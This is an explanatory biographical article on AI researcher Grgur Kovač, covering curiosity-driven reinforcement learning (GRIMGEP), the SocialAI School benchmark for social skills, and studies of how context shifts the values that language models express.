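# Grgur Kovač: education, doctoral research in the Inria Flowers team, and the move from social agents to values in language models

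## Education, industry work and the Flowers team

Grgur Kovač is an AI researcher who trained in Zagreb and worked for six years in the Flowers team of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Kovač defended a doctorate in Bordeaux on 5 November 2025. The research deals with the social and cultural side of AI: the skills an artificial agent needs to learn from others, the values that language models express, and the way text changes when models learn from other models' text. The work on values is the best known. Kovač's CV lists at least 90 citations for a paper on how strongly a language model's answers depend on context, and at least 33,000 visits to a public ranking of models that grew out of the paper.

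Kovač published only on reinforcement learning (RL) agents up to 2022 and began publishing on large language models (LLMs) in 2023. In RL, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network, which lets the agent work directly from camera images. An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating this prediction. Each prediction depends on all the text before it, so a change early in a conversation can alter later answers.

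### Zagreb, 2014 to 2019

Kovač earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, where Zoran Kalafatić advised both theses. The bachelor's thesis, completed during studies from October 2014 to June 2017, was on a software framework for training feed-forward, fully connected neural networks, a basic design in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The master's thesis, completed during studies from October 2017 to June 2019, was on multiple object tracking with deep learning, which means following several moving things through a video without mixing them up.

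Kovač also worked as a student research engineer at the Zagreb company Microblink from July 2017 to September 2019, a period that included the whole of the master's. Much of the work was in computer vision, designing and training networks for products that read text in images or sorted images into categories. One system sorted receipts by their text, and Kovač reports that it handled at least 200 million a year. Another project produced a training method for binary neural networks, which need much less memory and arithmetic than ordinary networks because their internal numbers can take only two values. Kovač reports a large gain in efficiency with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method placed sixth among 19 teams in the MicroNet challenge at NeurIPS 2019, a contest in building efficient networks.

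### Bordeaux and the Flowers team

In November 2019 Kovač moved to Inria as a research engineer and worked there until January 2022 on two projects, one on how RL agents explore and one on simulated environments for testing their social skills. Kovač's CV gives two start dates for the doctorate, March 2022 in the list of jobs and March 2023 in the list of degrees. The earlier date is soon after the engineering post ended, and the later one could be the date of formal enrolment, though that is a guess. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of Inria directed the thesis, *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (2025), according to its title page. The co-director was Peter Ford Dominey, a research director at the French research council CNRS and the University of Burgundy in Dijon.

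Oudeyer has led Flowers since 2008, after eight years at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory. In his *Short Bio*, he puts the team at more than 25 people. France's national directory of research units (RNSR) lists the team as *FLOWERS Interactions, exploration et apprentissage en robotique développementale et sociale* (2025). The French title translates roughly as "interactions, exploration and learning in developmental and social robotics", where "developmental" refers to child development. The team builds computer models of how children learn and then tries to turn those models into better learning machines.

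The Flowers team's central subject is curiosity. Children practise many things that no one has asked them to do, and psychologists call this drive intrinsic motivation. In *Mind of an AI* (2021), journalist Agnès Vernet describes Oudeyer's attempt to give machines a similar drive. Oudeyer's theory about humans, the Learning Progress Hypothesis, is that people are drawn to activities they are getting better at. Learning progress is how fast a learner is improving at a goal. It is close to zero both for tasks the learner has already mastered and for tasks it cannot do at all, so a learner that follows it practises the tasks in between.

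Such a rule is useful for machines because an agent left alone in a large environment has no list of tasks and no rewards for completing them. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, point out that some of the tasks it could try will be easy and some impossible, so to master as many of the learnable ones as possible, it has to choose what to practise. Flowers researchers call their general scheme for this an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, stores what happened, trains on the stored experience and picks again. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, call learning "autotelic" when the learner generates, selects and orders its own goals.

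### GRIMGEP: curiosity without the television

Kovač's first project at Inria brought learning progress to deep RL agents that see only images. Earlier agents of this kind had mostly relied on hand-defined goals, such as the position of an object. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) had partly moved beyond such goals, but its method did not use deep RL, and its image model had to finish training before exploration began. Kovač worked on the new system with Oudeyer and Adrien Laversanne-Finot, who was also in Flowers. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020), short for Goal Regions guided Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Process, first described the system in August 2020, and a revised version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* in 2022.

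An agent that sets its own goals as images faces two problems. It isn't told how close its current image is to the goal image, so it has to learn its own measure of success. It also can't create goals by colouring pixels at random, because almost no such image matches anything in its world. The simple solution is to choose goals from the images it has already seen, but most of those come from near the starting point, so algorithms usually favour the rare ones.

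Kovač and colleagues studied two algorithms of this type. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short lists of numbers, and both reward the agent for ending up close to its goal in that compressed form. Skewfit, an existing method, favours goals that the autoencoder assigns a low probability. CountBased shrinks every image to 3 by 3 pixels in 64 colours, counts how often each thumbnail has come up, and favours goals whose thumbnails have low counts.

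Choosing goals by rarity works poorly when part of the environment is unpredictable. Suppose a television shows random pictures. Nearly every picture is new, so the algorithm keeps selecting them as goals, but the agent can almost never reach them because it cannot control which one appears. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It wastes practice and can also lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it had already learned.

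GRIMGEP leaves the novelty-seeking algorithm as it is and restricts where it may look. First it sorts all the images seen so far into clusters. It passes them through part of YOLO-V3, a network that other researchers had already trained to detect objects, then reduces the result to fewer dimensions and fits a statistical model that groups similar images. Next it estimates progress in each cluster. The agent keeps a record of every goal it has attempted and the last image it reached, and at the start of each epoch (a round of exploration and training) it scores all those attempts again with its current reward function. That reward function is itself still changing, so old scores would not be comparable with new ones. For each cluster the system averages the scores by epoch, keeps the last $l$ epochs, and compares the older half with the newer half:

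$$\mathrm{ALP} = \left|\,\text{mean score in one half} - \text{mean score in the other half}\,\right|$$

Absolute learning progress (ALP) is the size of the change in a cluster's average score, whether the score rises or falls. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 both give an ALP of 0.3, so the agent also goes back to practise something it is forgetting. Scores for the television stay low throughout, so its ALP stays near zero.

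A multi-armed bandit, a standard method for dividing attempts among options with different payoffs, then picks a cluster, with ALP as the payoff. Goals outside that cluster get probability zero. Inside it the original algorithm chooses as before, so that the final probability of a goal $g$ is

$$p(g) \propto p_{\text{cluster}}(g)\; p_{\text{novelty}}(g)$$

where $p_{\text{cluster}}$ is the same for every goal in the chosen cluster. The agent still looks for novelty, but mostly in regions where its performance is changing.

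For the main test, the team built Explore3D, a simulation of three rooms (a TV room, a gallery and an office) containing 14 objects, which the agent sees in first person. The agent has seven continuous actions: four for moving, two for turning the camera and one for switching the television on or off. Each episode starts in the TV room, with the agent facing a clock and the television off. Turning the television on shows one of 50,000 photographs at random, and at every later step there is a one in ten chance of a new one. The agent therefore causes its own distraction, which is a harder case than noise that occurs regardless of its actions. To test the agents, the researchers gave them 20 goal images that covered every object except the television. They compared the objects in view at the end of each attempt with those in the goal image using the F1 score, which is 1 when the two sets of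 objects match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Kovač and colleagues ran each version 15 times. The Skewfit setting α ranges from 0 (all seen images are equally likely as goals) to −1 (the strongest preference for rare ones). The results after 1,000 epochs were as follows:

| Algorithm | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | TV goals alone | TV goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
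| CountBased | 0.147 | 0.477 | 79.6% | 10.1% |
| Skewfit, α = −0.25 | 0.332 | 0.516 | 45.0% | 10.1% |
| Skewfit, α = −0.75 | 0.369 | 0.537 | 23.2% | 14.6% |

All three improvements were statistically significant. CountBased on its own directed four fifths of its goals at the live television, and both algorithms got worse during training only when they ran without GRIMGEP. Still, the best score was 0.537, so the agent was far from reaching the test goals reliably.

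Avoiding the television cannot be the whole explanation. In the last row, the share of television goals fell by less than nine percentage points, yet the score rose by 0.168. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the clusters but had CountBased choose among them at random instead of by learning progress, and the agent still did not get stuck on the television. Early on, many clusters contained mostly pictures of the clock, so a random choice seldom landed on the television. But the agent stayed near the clock and rarely set itself goals in the gallery or the office. So for CountBased, the clusters alone were enough to keep the agent from getting stuck on the television, and learning progress moved it on to the other rooms, which is somewhat different from what the noisy TV story suggests.

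The clusters also depend a good deal on the object detector, which already encodes what everyday objects look like. The agent gets no labels or hand-written goals, but it does not start from raw pixels alone, and Kovač and colleagues acknowledged that, because of the detector, their system relies on realistic 3D scenes. They ran experiments in a simpler 2D world as well, but none on a physical robot, where distractions would be more varied than one television. They also pointed out that searching for diverse behaviour does not favour behaviour that people find acceptable, and they wanted future systems to combine exploration with some way of respecting human values.

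### Collaborators

Oudeyer is a co-author of every paper on Kovač's publication list. The other co-authors vary with the subject, and several already had ties to the team. Rémy Portelas had worked with Oudeyer on goal exploration. Cédric Colas was first author of *CURIOUS* and, with Karch and colleagues, of *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals. Katja Hofmann is listed in Oudeyer's *phd students* as co-supervisor of Laetitia Teodorescu, another Flowers student. Jérémy Perez enrolled as a doctoral student in Flowers in September 2023, under Clément Moulin-Frier. Perez's project, described in *RELIER LA THÉORIE DE L'ÉVOLUTION CULTURELLE AUX CONCEPTS ET MODÈLES* (2023), links the theory of cultural evolution to AI.

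| Collaborator | Work shared with Kovač |
|---|---|
| Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (Inria, head of Flowers) | All papers |
| Adrien Laversanne-Finot (Inria, Flowers) | GRIMGEP |
| Rémy Portelas | Social skills in agents (2021, as joint first author, to 2024); values in LLMs (2023, 2024); training on generated text (2025) |
| Katja Hofmann | Social skills in agents (2021) |
| Peter Ford Dominey (CNRS and University of Burgundy) | Social skills in agents (2023, 2024); values in LLMs (2023, 2024); training on generated text (2025) |
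| Masataka Sawayama | Values in LLMs (2023, 2024) |
| Cédric Colas | Values in LLMs (2023); chains of LLM-written stories (2025) |
| Jérémy Perez (doctoral student, Flowers) | Chains of LLM-written stories (2025, as first author); training on generated text (2025, as joint first author) |

Portelas and Hofmann were Kovač's first new co-authors after GRIMGEP. Their workshop paper with Kovač and Oudeyer came out in June 2021, while Kovač was still an engineer and GRIMGEP was under revision. In it, the agent shares a room with a second character.

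## Social skills in artificial agents

The second character is a scripted peer that follows fixed rules and does not learn. The agent has to interact with it correctly to earn a reward. *SocialAI 0.1* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) tested an RL agent in a first environment of this kind, and *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) expanded the idea into a full benchmark.

In 2022 Kovač rebuilt the project around developmental psychology, now as sole rather than joint first author. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) first described the new version, and a journal article, *The SocialAI school* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), followed in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*. The thesis covers only the rebuilt version.

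The SocialAI School asks what a system must be able to do to enter an existing human culture, by which Kovač means learning from the culture, improving it and teaching it to others. Much of the earlier research on social agents involved training several agents together to see whether cooperation or communication would emerge. A child, by contrast, has to learn the language and customs that the people around it already have.

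### The 2021 benchmark

Kovač and colleagues started from an old disagreement in psychology. Jean Piaget thought that a child develops mainly by exploring alone, like a little scientist. Lev Vygotsky thought that many higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within one person. Deep RL research was mostly about moving around and handling objects, which put it closer to Piaget's view. The same was true of GRIMGEP, whose agent explored its three rooms alone.

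The team also argued that peers differ from complicated objects because they have intentions, moods and knowledge, all of which change. A person may, for instance, give directions only to someone who asks politely. The team therefore expected agents to need different methods for peers than for objects, perhaps including different network designs.

The benchmark has six small grid worlds (rooms made of square cells) and a seventh environment that picks one of the six at random. In TalkItOut, the agent must leave through the correct one of four doors. Two guides give directions, but one lies. A wizard will reveal which guide is lying if the agent greets him politely. In CoinThief, a thief demands all the agent's coins, and the agent must hand over exactly as many as the thief can see. In Help, one character presses a switch so the other can leave. The agent trains as the one who leaves, and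 the researchers then test it as the helper.

Kovač and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update. They ran each version 16 times, for 30 million steps. The agents essentially failed in every environment. In TalkItOut, the plain PPO agent ended with a 25% success rate, the same as choosing a door at random. An agent with an extra reward for exploration solved the task when the team removed the lying guide, but the same kind of agent reached only 12% with the liar present.

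CoinThief gives the clearest evidence of a social difficulty. The agent handed over the right number of coins 45% of the time in the normal version, and 81% when the coins in the thief's view looked different from the rest, so that it no longer had to work out what the thief saw. In Help, it learned to leave the room almost perfectly in under two million steps, but then succeeded at most 15% of the time as the helper. Those successes were largely accidental, because the agent still acted as if it had to leave and sometimes pressed a switch by chance.

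Each of these puzzles mixes several skills, so the team had to build a separate simplified version to find out which skill was causing the trouble. The SocialAI School makes such variants much easier to produce.

### Ideas from Tomasello and Bruner

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares how children and other great apes develop, places a turning point at about nine months of age, when children begin to understand that they and a partner share one goal but have separate roles. One sign of this is joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so together.

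Understanding a pointing gesture takes a similar kind of reasoning. The same gesture can mean different things, so the viewer has to work out what the person pointing wants them to think. If two people are looking for a ball and one points at a cupboard, they probably mean that the ball is inside. Tomasello also describes role reversal, in which someone learns a partner's role in an activity while playing only their own. For example, when an adult tickles a child's arm, the child may tickle the adult's arm back.

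Tomasello thinks this turning point is uniquely human, but other researchers disagree. Kovač takes no position on this and uses the theory because it covers many social abilities and is based on clearly defined experiments, which a programmer can imitate.

The project also uses two ideas from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, formats and scaffolding. A format is a regular pattern of interaction. In peek-a-boo, something always disappears and comes back, but it can be a face or a toy, hidden behind a cloth or the adult's hands. Scaffolding is temporary help with the parts of a task that are still too hard for the learner. An adult helping a child build a pyramid of blocks may first build it in front of the child, later pass the blocks one at a time, and finally offer only a word of confirmation.

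### A room, a peer and an apple

In a typical SocialAI School environment, the agent is in a room with a peer and two boxes, one of which gives access to an apple. An episode lasts at most 80 steps, and the agent gets a larger reward the sooner it eats the apple. If it opens the wrong box, both boxes stop working, so it cannot try one and then the other.

The agent sees the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it as numbers that encode each object's type, colour and state. For the peer, the numbers also encode where it is looking, where it is pointing and what it last did. The agent therefore receives the direction of a gesture without having to recognise an outstretched arm in a picture, but it has to learn what to do with that information. It also receives everything the characters have said.

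At each step the agent can turn left or right, move forward, use an object, do nothing or end the episode. It can also speak by choosing one of four sentence templates and one of 16 words to fill it.

In many of the experiments, the peer first turns towards the agent and waits for eye contact, which requires the two to face each other along the same row or column. The peer then walks to a spot where its gesture will be unambiguous and points to the correct box. The agent has to open that box and eat the apple.

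Researchers generate variants of this scene with a parameter tree. At the top, they choose whether the peer gives information, collaborates or competes with the agent. Each choice leads to further ones. For a peer that gives information, these include:

- the objects in the room, such as boxes, levers or doors
- how the agent must introduce itself: not at all, by eye contact, by uttering "Help, please", or by doing both at once
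- the kind of clue: pointing, naming a colour, indicating distance with words such as "Hot" and "Cold", or demonstrating the solution

At the start of each episode, the program picks a value for every parameter that applies and builds the room. A researcher can fix all the parameters except one, or remove the peer to see how the agent performs without a social problem. The code is open, and the project's website, *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues), links to an online demo where visitors can explore the environments and trees.

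Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that this is a heavily simplified social world, with fixed phrases, a small grid and no human or learning partners. They chose scripted peers to isolate one ability at a time. But a scripted peer is far more predictable than a person, so an agent could succeed by learning the script without understanding anything about the peer. Tests that change the situation after training are therefore the most informative.

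### Pointing, role reversal and scaffolding

Kovač and colleagues ran three main experiments with PPO agents, each with eight training runs using different random seeds (the journal article gives nine for role reversal). In the first two, the agent also received a small exploration bonus for seeing a variety of things within an episode.

The pointing experiment follows a 2005 study by Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello, in which an adult hid a toy in one of two boxes and pointed to that box. Children aged 14 months could use the gesture to find the toy. The RL agent learned to follow pointing with boxes, switches, levers, marbles and generators. It also learned to use a door, but only in a room with one door and no peer. The test combined the two skills, with two doors and a peer pointing to one of them.

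The agent succeeded in 95.2% of episodes in training but only 45.2% in the test, about what it would get by guessing. Kovač and colleagues concluded that it could learn what pointing meant in familiar situations but could not apply this in a new one. The training may have contributed to the failure, because every door the agent had seen was the right one and it had never had a reason to look for help with doors. In similar experiments with spoken clues about colour and distance, agents again succeeded in training and failed with doors.

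To test role reversal, the team adapted a 2012 study by Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello, in which children who had practised one role in a two-person task mastered the other role faster than children who had not. Apes showed no such advantage. In the RL version, called MarblePass, the partner in role A pushes a marble across the room and the partner in role B redirects it into a generator, which produces an apple for each of them.

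The researchers trained one agent in role B and another in a version without a peer, where the marble was already on the right side of the room, so that both would know how marbles move before learning role A. The agent that had practised alone learned role A slightly faster. Kovač and colleagues think this is because role B had taught the other agent to wait for its partner, whereas in role A it had to push the marble straight away.

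They then broadened both agents' training by adding both roles of six other collaborative tasks. The disadvantage disappeared, but practice with a partner still gave the agent no advantage in learning the partner's role. This was also a fairer test than Help had been in 2021, because the agent had a chance to learn the new role and the researchers measured how quickly it did so.

The scaffolding experiment had a more positive result. The agent had to make eye contact and say "Help, please", after which the peer indicated how close the agent was to the correct object. The team used an agent without an exploration bonus and changed its training environments instead. One group trained only on the full task, with six kinds of objects. A second group began with a mix of four versions of the introduction, some of which left out the eye contact, the request or both. A third group also trained in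 rooms where the peer fetched the apple and left it for the agent to eat. Once agents in the second and third groups reached a set success rate, they trained only on the full task.

Only the scaffolded agents solved the full task, and those with the most varied help learned it fastest. Kovač and colleagues count 18 and 36 training environments for the two scaffolded groups, although the combinations they describe would make 24 and 48. In a separate experiment, an agent with an exploration bonus learned the same introduction without scaffolding. The difficulty was therefore probably discovering the right sequence of actions, and either easier practice or more exploration could overcome it. The researchers suggested that future versions could use learning progress, the measure GRIMGEP uses, to choose what the agent practises next.

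Unlike the other two experiments, this one tested the agents on a task they had practised. It shows that scaffolding helps an agent learn a longer format, but not whether the agent can use that format in a new situation.

Smaller experiments exposed other limits. When the peer gave random clues before the introduction and useful ones after it, the agent could not tell them apart well enough to solve the task. Another agent partly learned to eat the apple out of the peer's sight, but it did worse than an agent with no peer to avoid. In a test of imitation, the peer demonstrated how to use an object, and the agent later had to copy the peer's use of an unfamiliar one. With a large exploration bonus, the agent focused so much on the peer that it neglected the task, much as GRIMGEP's predecessors had become stuck on the television. With a small bonus, it ignored the demonstrations and learned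 to use the training objects on its own, which did not help with the new one.

### Language models as agents

Kovač and colleagues also tested LLMs in the same kind of room, without further training. A program turned each observation into text and gave the model a few worked examples, the last three steps of the current episode and a request for the next action. If the reply contained the name of an available action, the program carried it out. Otherwise the agent did nothing for that step.

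The team compared six models, the newest being 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a room with one box and no peer, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, succeeded in all ten test environments after seeing six examples. In the social task, a peer named the colour of the box with the apple. GPT-4 chose correctly in 15 of 20 environments after five examples, and no other model did better than chance.

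The researchers then changed the examples so that the peer gave clues only about other objects, such as doors and levers, and a box appeared only in a room without a peer. GPT-4's success rate fell to 55%, and the team concluded that the model was choosing a box at random.

Kovač and colleagues were impressed that GPT-4 had learned the original task from so few examples, but said that stronger conclusions would need more detailed experiments. GPT-4 solved 15 environments in the first test and 11 in the second. An agent that opened boxes at random would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 probably used the clue in the first test. But a difference of four environments is too small to show that changing the examples made GPT-4 perform worse. The task was also easier than those the RL agents had faced, since it used only boxes and required no introduction.

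For the thesis, Kovač ran a follow-up with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The instructions explained how the environment worked but not the peer's purpose or how to interpret its words. GPT-4.1 behaved to some extent as if it had understood the clue, but a performance gap remained, and the size of the gap seemed to depend on the problem. The results come from particular models given simple prompts, so they are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

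Kovač is also cautious about treating a correct answer as evidence of understanding. In an example from the thesis, GPT-4 drew bookshelves with books and plants, and the user then asked it to "make it all black". It sensibly darkened the picture instead of returning a black rectangle, but it had also drawn a plant growing out of a book. A person who understood the first request probably wouldn't have made that mistake, so the model may have reached the sensible response in some other way. Kovač also cites research in which trivial changes to standard psychological puzzles sharply reduced LLMs' scores. Since 2023, Kovač had been studying a similar sensitivity in the values that LLMs express.

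## The move to values expressed by language models

In July 2023, Kovač and colleagues posted online both The SocialAI School and their first paper on the values of language models, so the two subjects overlapped. In the thesis, Kovač connects them through culture, moving from how a system could enter a culture to how to describe the culture that a trained LLM already contains. Values are only one part of a culture, but social psychologists have long used them to compare societies and individuals, and have well-tested questionnaires for measuring them.

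### One model, many perspectives

By 2023 several research groups had given LLMs questionnaires written for people and drawn conclusions about the models' personality or values. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that this treats an LLM as an individual. Reading an encyclopedia article about jazz would barely change most people's answers about their values. The questionnaires depend on this stability, which nobody had shown in LLMs.

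The team proposed thinking of an LLM as a "superposition of perspectives". A perspective is the point of view, including values and traits, that a given context leads the model to express. LLMs learn from text by many people who disagree about what matters, and the human feedback that companies use to refine them also comes from many people. The term "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a combination of states until a measurement leaves it in one of them. In the analogy, the prompt corresponds to the measurement. Kovač and colleagues argued that no prompt is neutral, because even the choice of language affects which values a model expresses.

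Other researchers had already compared LLMs to actors who choose a character to suit the context. The concept of a perspective is broader because it also covers text with no character behind it, such as a machine-generated log file or a program written by thousands of people. Either can influence what the model writes next.

Some of this dependence on context is useful. A model told to play a tyrant should express a tyrant's values. Kovač and colleagues were more concerned about what they called unexpected perspective shifts, changes in expressed values caused by context seemingly unrelated to values.

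### Measuring values

The main measure in this research comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes ten basic personal values in four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by society's standards), power (status and control over people and resources) |
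| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social norms), tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, for example, is opposite universalism. According to the theory, people everywhere have the same ten values but rank them differently.

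The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values with 40 short descriptions of people. One describes a man who wants to live in secure surroundings and avoids danger. For each description, the respondent chooses one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In their later work, Kovač and colleagues converted the answers to numbers, subtracted the respondent's average answer from each, and averaged the results for each value. The subtraction matters because the theory is about priorities. Someone who answers "very much like me" to all 40 descriptions has expressed no priorities and scores zero on every value.

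### Chess, C++ and gospel

For the 2023 tests, Kovač and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked each question separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and repeated the whole questionnaire with 50 random orderings of the answer options. They varied the context in three ways:

- a short conversation with a simulated user about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke
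- the format of the question, which could be a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six kinds of music

The conversations and the formats each produced statistically significant changes in all ten values, and the music articles did so in all but power. The team also found similar effects with a questionnaire on cultural values based on Geert Hofstede's comparisons of countries.

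To compare these changes with changes in people, the researchers used Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score in context A} - \text{mean score in context B}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The largest difference, 5.86, was for power, which was much higher when the question came as C++ code than as a chat message. In the human studies that the team used for comparison, the largest change was 0.53, both for conformity among young adults followed from age 20 to 28 and for benevolence among people who had read a text designed to increase it.

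These two numbers are less comparable than they look, because the denominator is the variation between people in the human studies and the variation between orderings of the answer options for GPT-3.5. Suppose a score moves by half a point. If people typically differ by one point, $d$ is 0.5, but if reordering the options typically changes the score by only a tenth of a point, $d$ is 5. Kovač and colleagues considered their analogy between people and orderings sound, but acknowledged that it was imperfect. The figure of 5.86 means that the format had a far larger effect than the order of the options, not that the model's values moved eleven times as far as a person's.

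Another of the team's comparisons avoids much of this problem. For each ordering of the options, the team calculated the correlation between the model's value priorities in two contexts. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of priorities match perfectly, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. Between chat and C++, the average was 0.05, so the two sets were almost unrelated. Among the young adults, the average was 0.59 after eight years. But the same model's priorities mostly stayed the same when the chat message became a configuration file (0.86), and the correlation between any two music articles was at least 0.77. The music articles therefore had detectable but fairly modest effects.

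Some contexts were more closely related to values than others. Tradition scored much higher after the article on gospel than after the one on heavy metal, which many people could have predicted. The C++ result is better evidence of an unexpected shift, because it is hard to see why a programming language would raise a model's score for power.

The team then compared six models across the text formats, and none was the most stable on every measure. They also warned that a model that gives the same reply to every question will look perfectly stable, so researchers must first check that it can do the task.

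### Changing values on purpose

Kovač and colleagues also measured perspective controllability, or how far a model expresses the values that a prompt tells it to express. They told each model, for instance, that it was a person who cared far more than others about power and achievement, and then gave it the questionnaire. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, they calculated

$$C = \text{mean score on the target values} - \text{mean score on the other values}$$

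and averaged the result over the different sets of target values. A score near zero means that the instruction had no effect.

They tested 16 models with the PVQ, the cultural questionnaire and a personality questionnaire. They phrased the instruction in the second person ("You are a person...") or the third, and put it either in the user's message or, where the model had one, in the separate field for general instructions. The table gives the best result for six of the models, using 50 orderings of the answers:

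| Model | Personal values | Cultural values | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.681 | 0.184 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0.680 | 0.196 | 0.400 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.548 | 0.117 | 0.248 |
| Upstage LLaMA-66B | 0.520 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.518 | 0.258 | 0.376 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0.109 |

The original LLaMA-65B barely responded, but the version the company Upstage trained to follow instructions did much better. Several older or smaller models scored almost exactly zero. No single phrasing of the instruction worked best everywhere, and a model's rank depended on the questionnaire. The test is also fairly direct, since the prompt names the values that the questionnaire then measures.

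In a smaller experiment, the team gave GPT-3.5 only the name of a character from *The Lord of the Rings*. The model placed high value on power and low value on benevolence as the villain Sauron, and high value on hedonism as the hobbit Pippin. It could evidently infer values from a role, but the experiment did not test whether it would keep to the role after the conversation changed topic.

### Sticking to a role

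In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested 21 models from six families. They told each model to play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction, including Gandalf and the giant spider Shelob, and 50 famous real people, including Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened the conversation with a fixed message on grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After the two copies exchanged three messages, the researchers inserted a question from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) as the user's next message. With 60 fictional characters, five topics, 40 questions and five repetitions, they needed 60,000 answers to assess one model.

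They borrowed two measures of stability from psychology. Rank-order stability is whether people in a population keep their order on a value across contexts, such as whether Jack values tradition more than Jane does both after a chat about chess and after a joke. Ipsative stability is whether one person's values keep their order, such as whether Jack values tradition more than benevolence in both contexts.

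An invented example shows how rank-order stability works. Three personas score 5, 4 and 1 on benevolence after talking about chess, and 4, 5 and 1 after a joke. The first two have swapped places and the third is still last. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is about 0.88, because the swap is small compared with the distance to the third persona. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, which are 1, 2, 3 in one context and 2, 1, 3 in the other. With $n$ personas and a difference $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of persona $i$, it is

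$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(1+1+0)}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

The stability tables in the 2023 paper use Pearson correlation. In the version of the new study published in *PLoS One*, Kovač and colleagues defined both measures with Spearman correlation, which gives more weight to a swap between two similar personas. They averaged the results over every pair of topics and, for rank-order stability, also over the ten values.

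The most stable model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral. Its rank-order stability was 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, compared with 0.24 and 0.46 for Alibaba's Qwen-72B. In general, the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Meta's LLaMA-2 and Microsoft's Phi. The same families did best on ipsative stability, which the team measured without assigning a persona. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84 and Qwen-72B 0.73.

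For people, rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Every model scored lower when it played personas, even though the people had lived through years of change and the models had only talked about a different topic. Kovač and colleagues stressed that, because the models faced such easy conditions, the comparison can show that a model is less stable than people but cannot show that it has human-like stability. This caution applies to Mixtral's ipsative stability of 0.84, which is higher than the human figures of 0.66 and 0.59.

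### Longer conversations

The team then lengthened the conversations, using only Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the fictional characters because of the cost. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, and most of the decline had occurred by message 35. Ipsative stability stayed high.

Both results would make sense if all the characters drifted towards the same priorities. Each character's priorities would then look similar from one topic to the next, but the differences between characters would shrink, so small fluctuations could change how the characters rank relative to one another. To check this, the researchers gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation, and treated the result as its neutral profile. As conversations grew longer, the characters' priorities, including Gandalf's and Sauron's, moved closer to that profile.

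Kovač and colleagues suspected that training models to be assistants was responsible, though they did not test this. In a shorter conference version of the study, they also worried that a model might appear to represent many cultures in a brief test but converge on a single overrepresented one in long conversations. The drift they measured makes this plausible, but they observed it in one model playing fantasy characters in English.

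### Donations, lost bags and prayer

Answers to a questionnaire may reveal little about what a model would do, so the team added three tasks. In the donation task, a fictional character decides how many of ten coins to give a beggar, who may be an elf, dwarf, orc, human or hobbit. In the stealing task, the character finds a bag of gold labelled with its owner's name and can keep it or try to return it. In the religion task, a real-world persona decides how much time to spend on activities such as prayer and reading holy texts. The researchers measured whether the personas' ranking stayed the same across conversation topics.

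| Task | Most stable model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Qwen-72B | 0.68 |
| Donation | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.31 |
| Stealing | GPT-3.5 (late 2023) | 0.16 |

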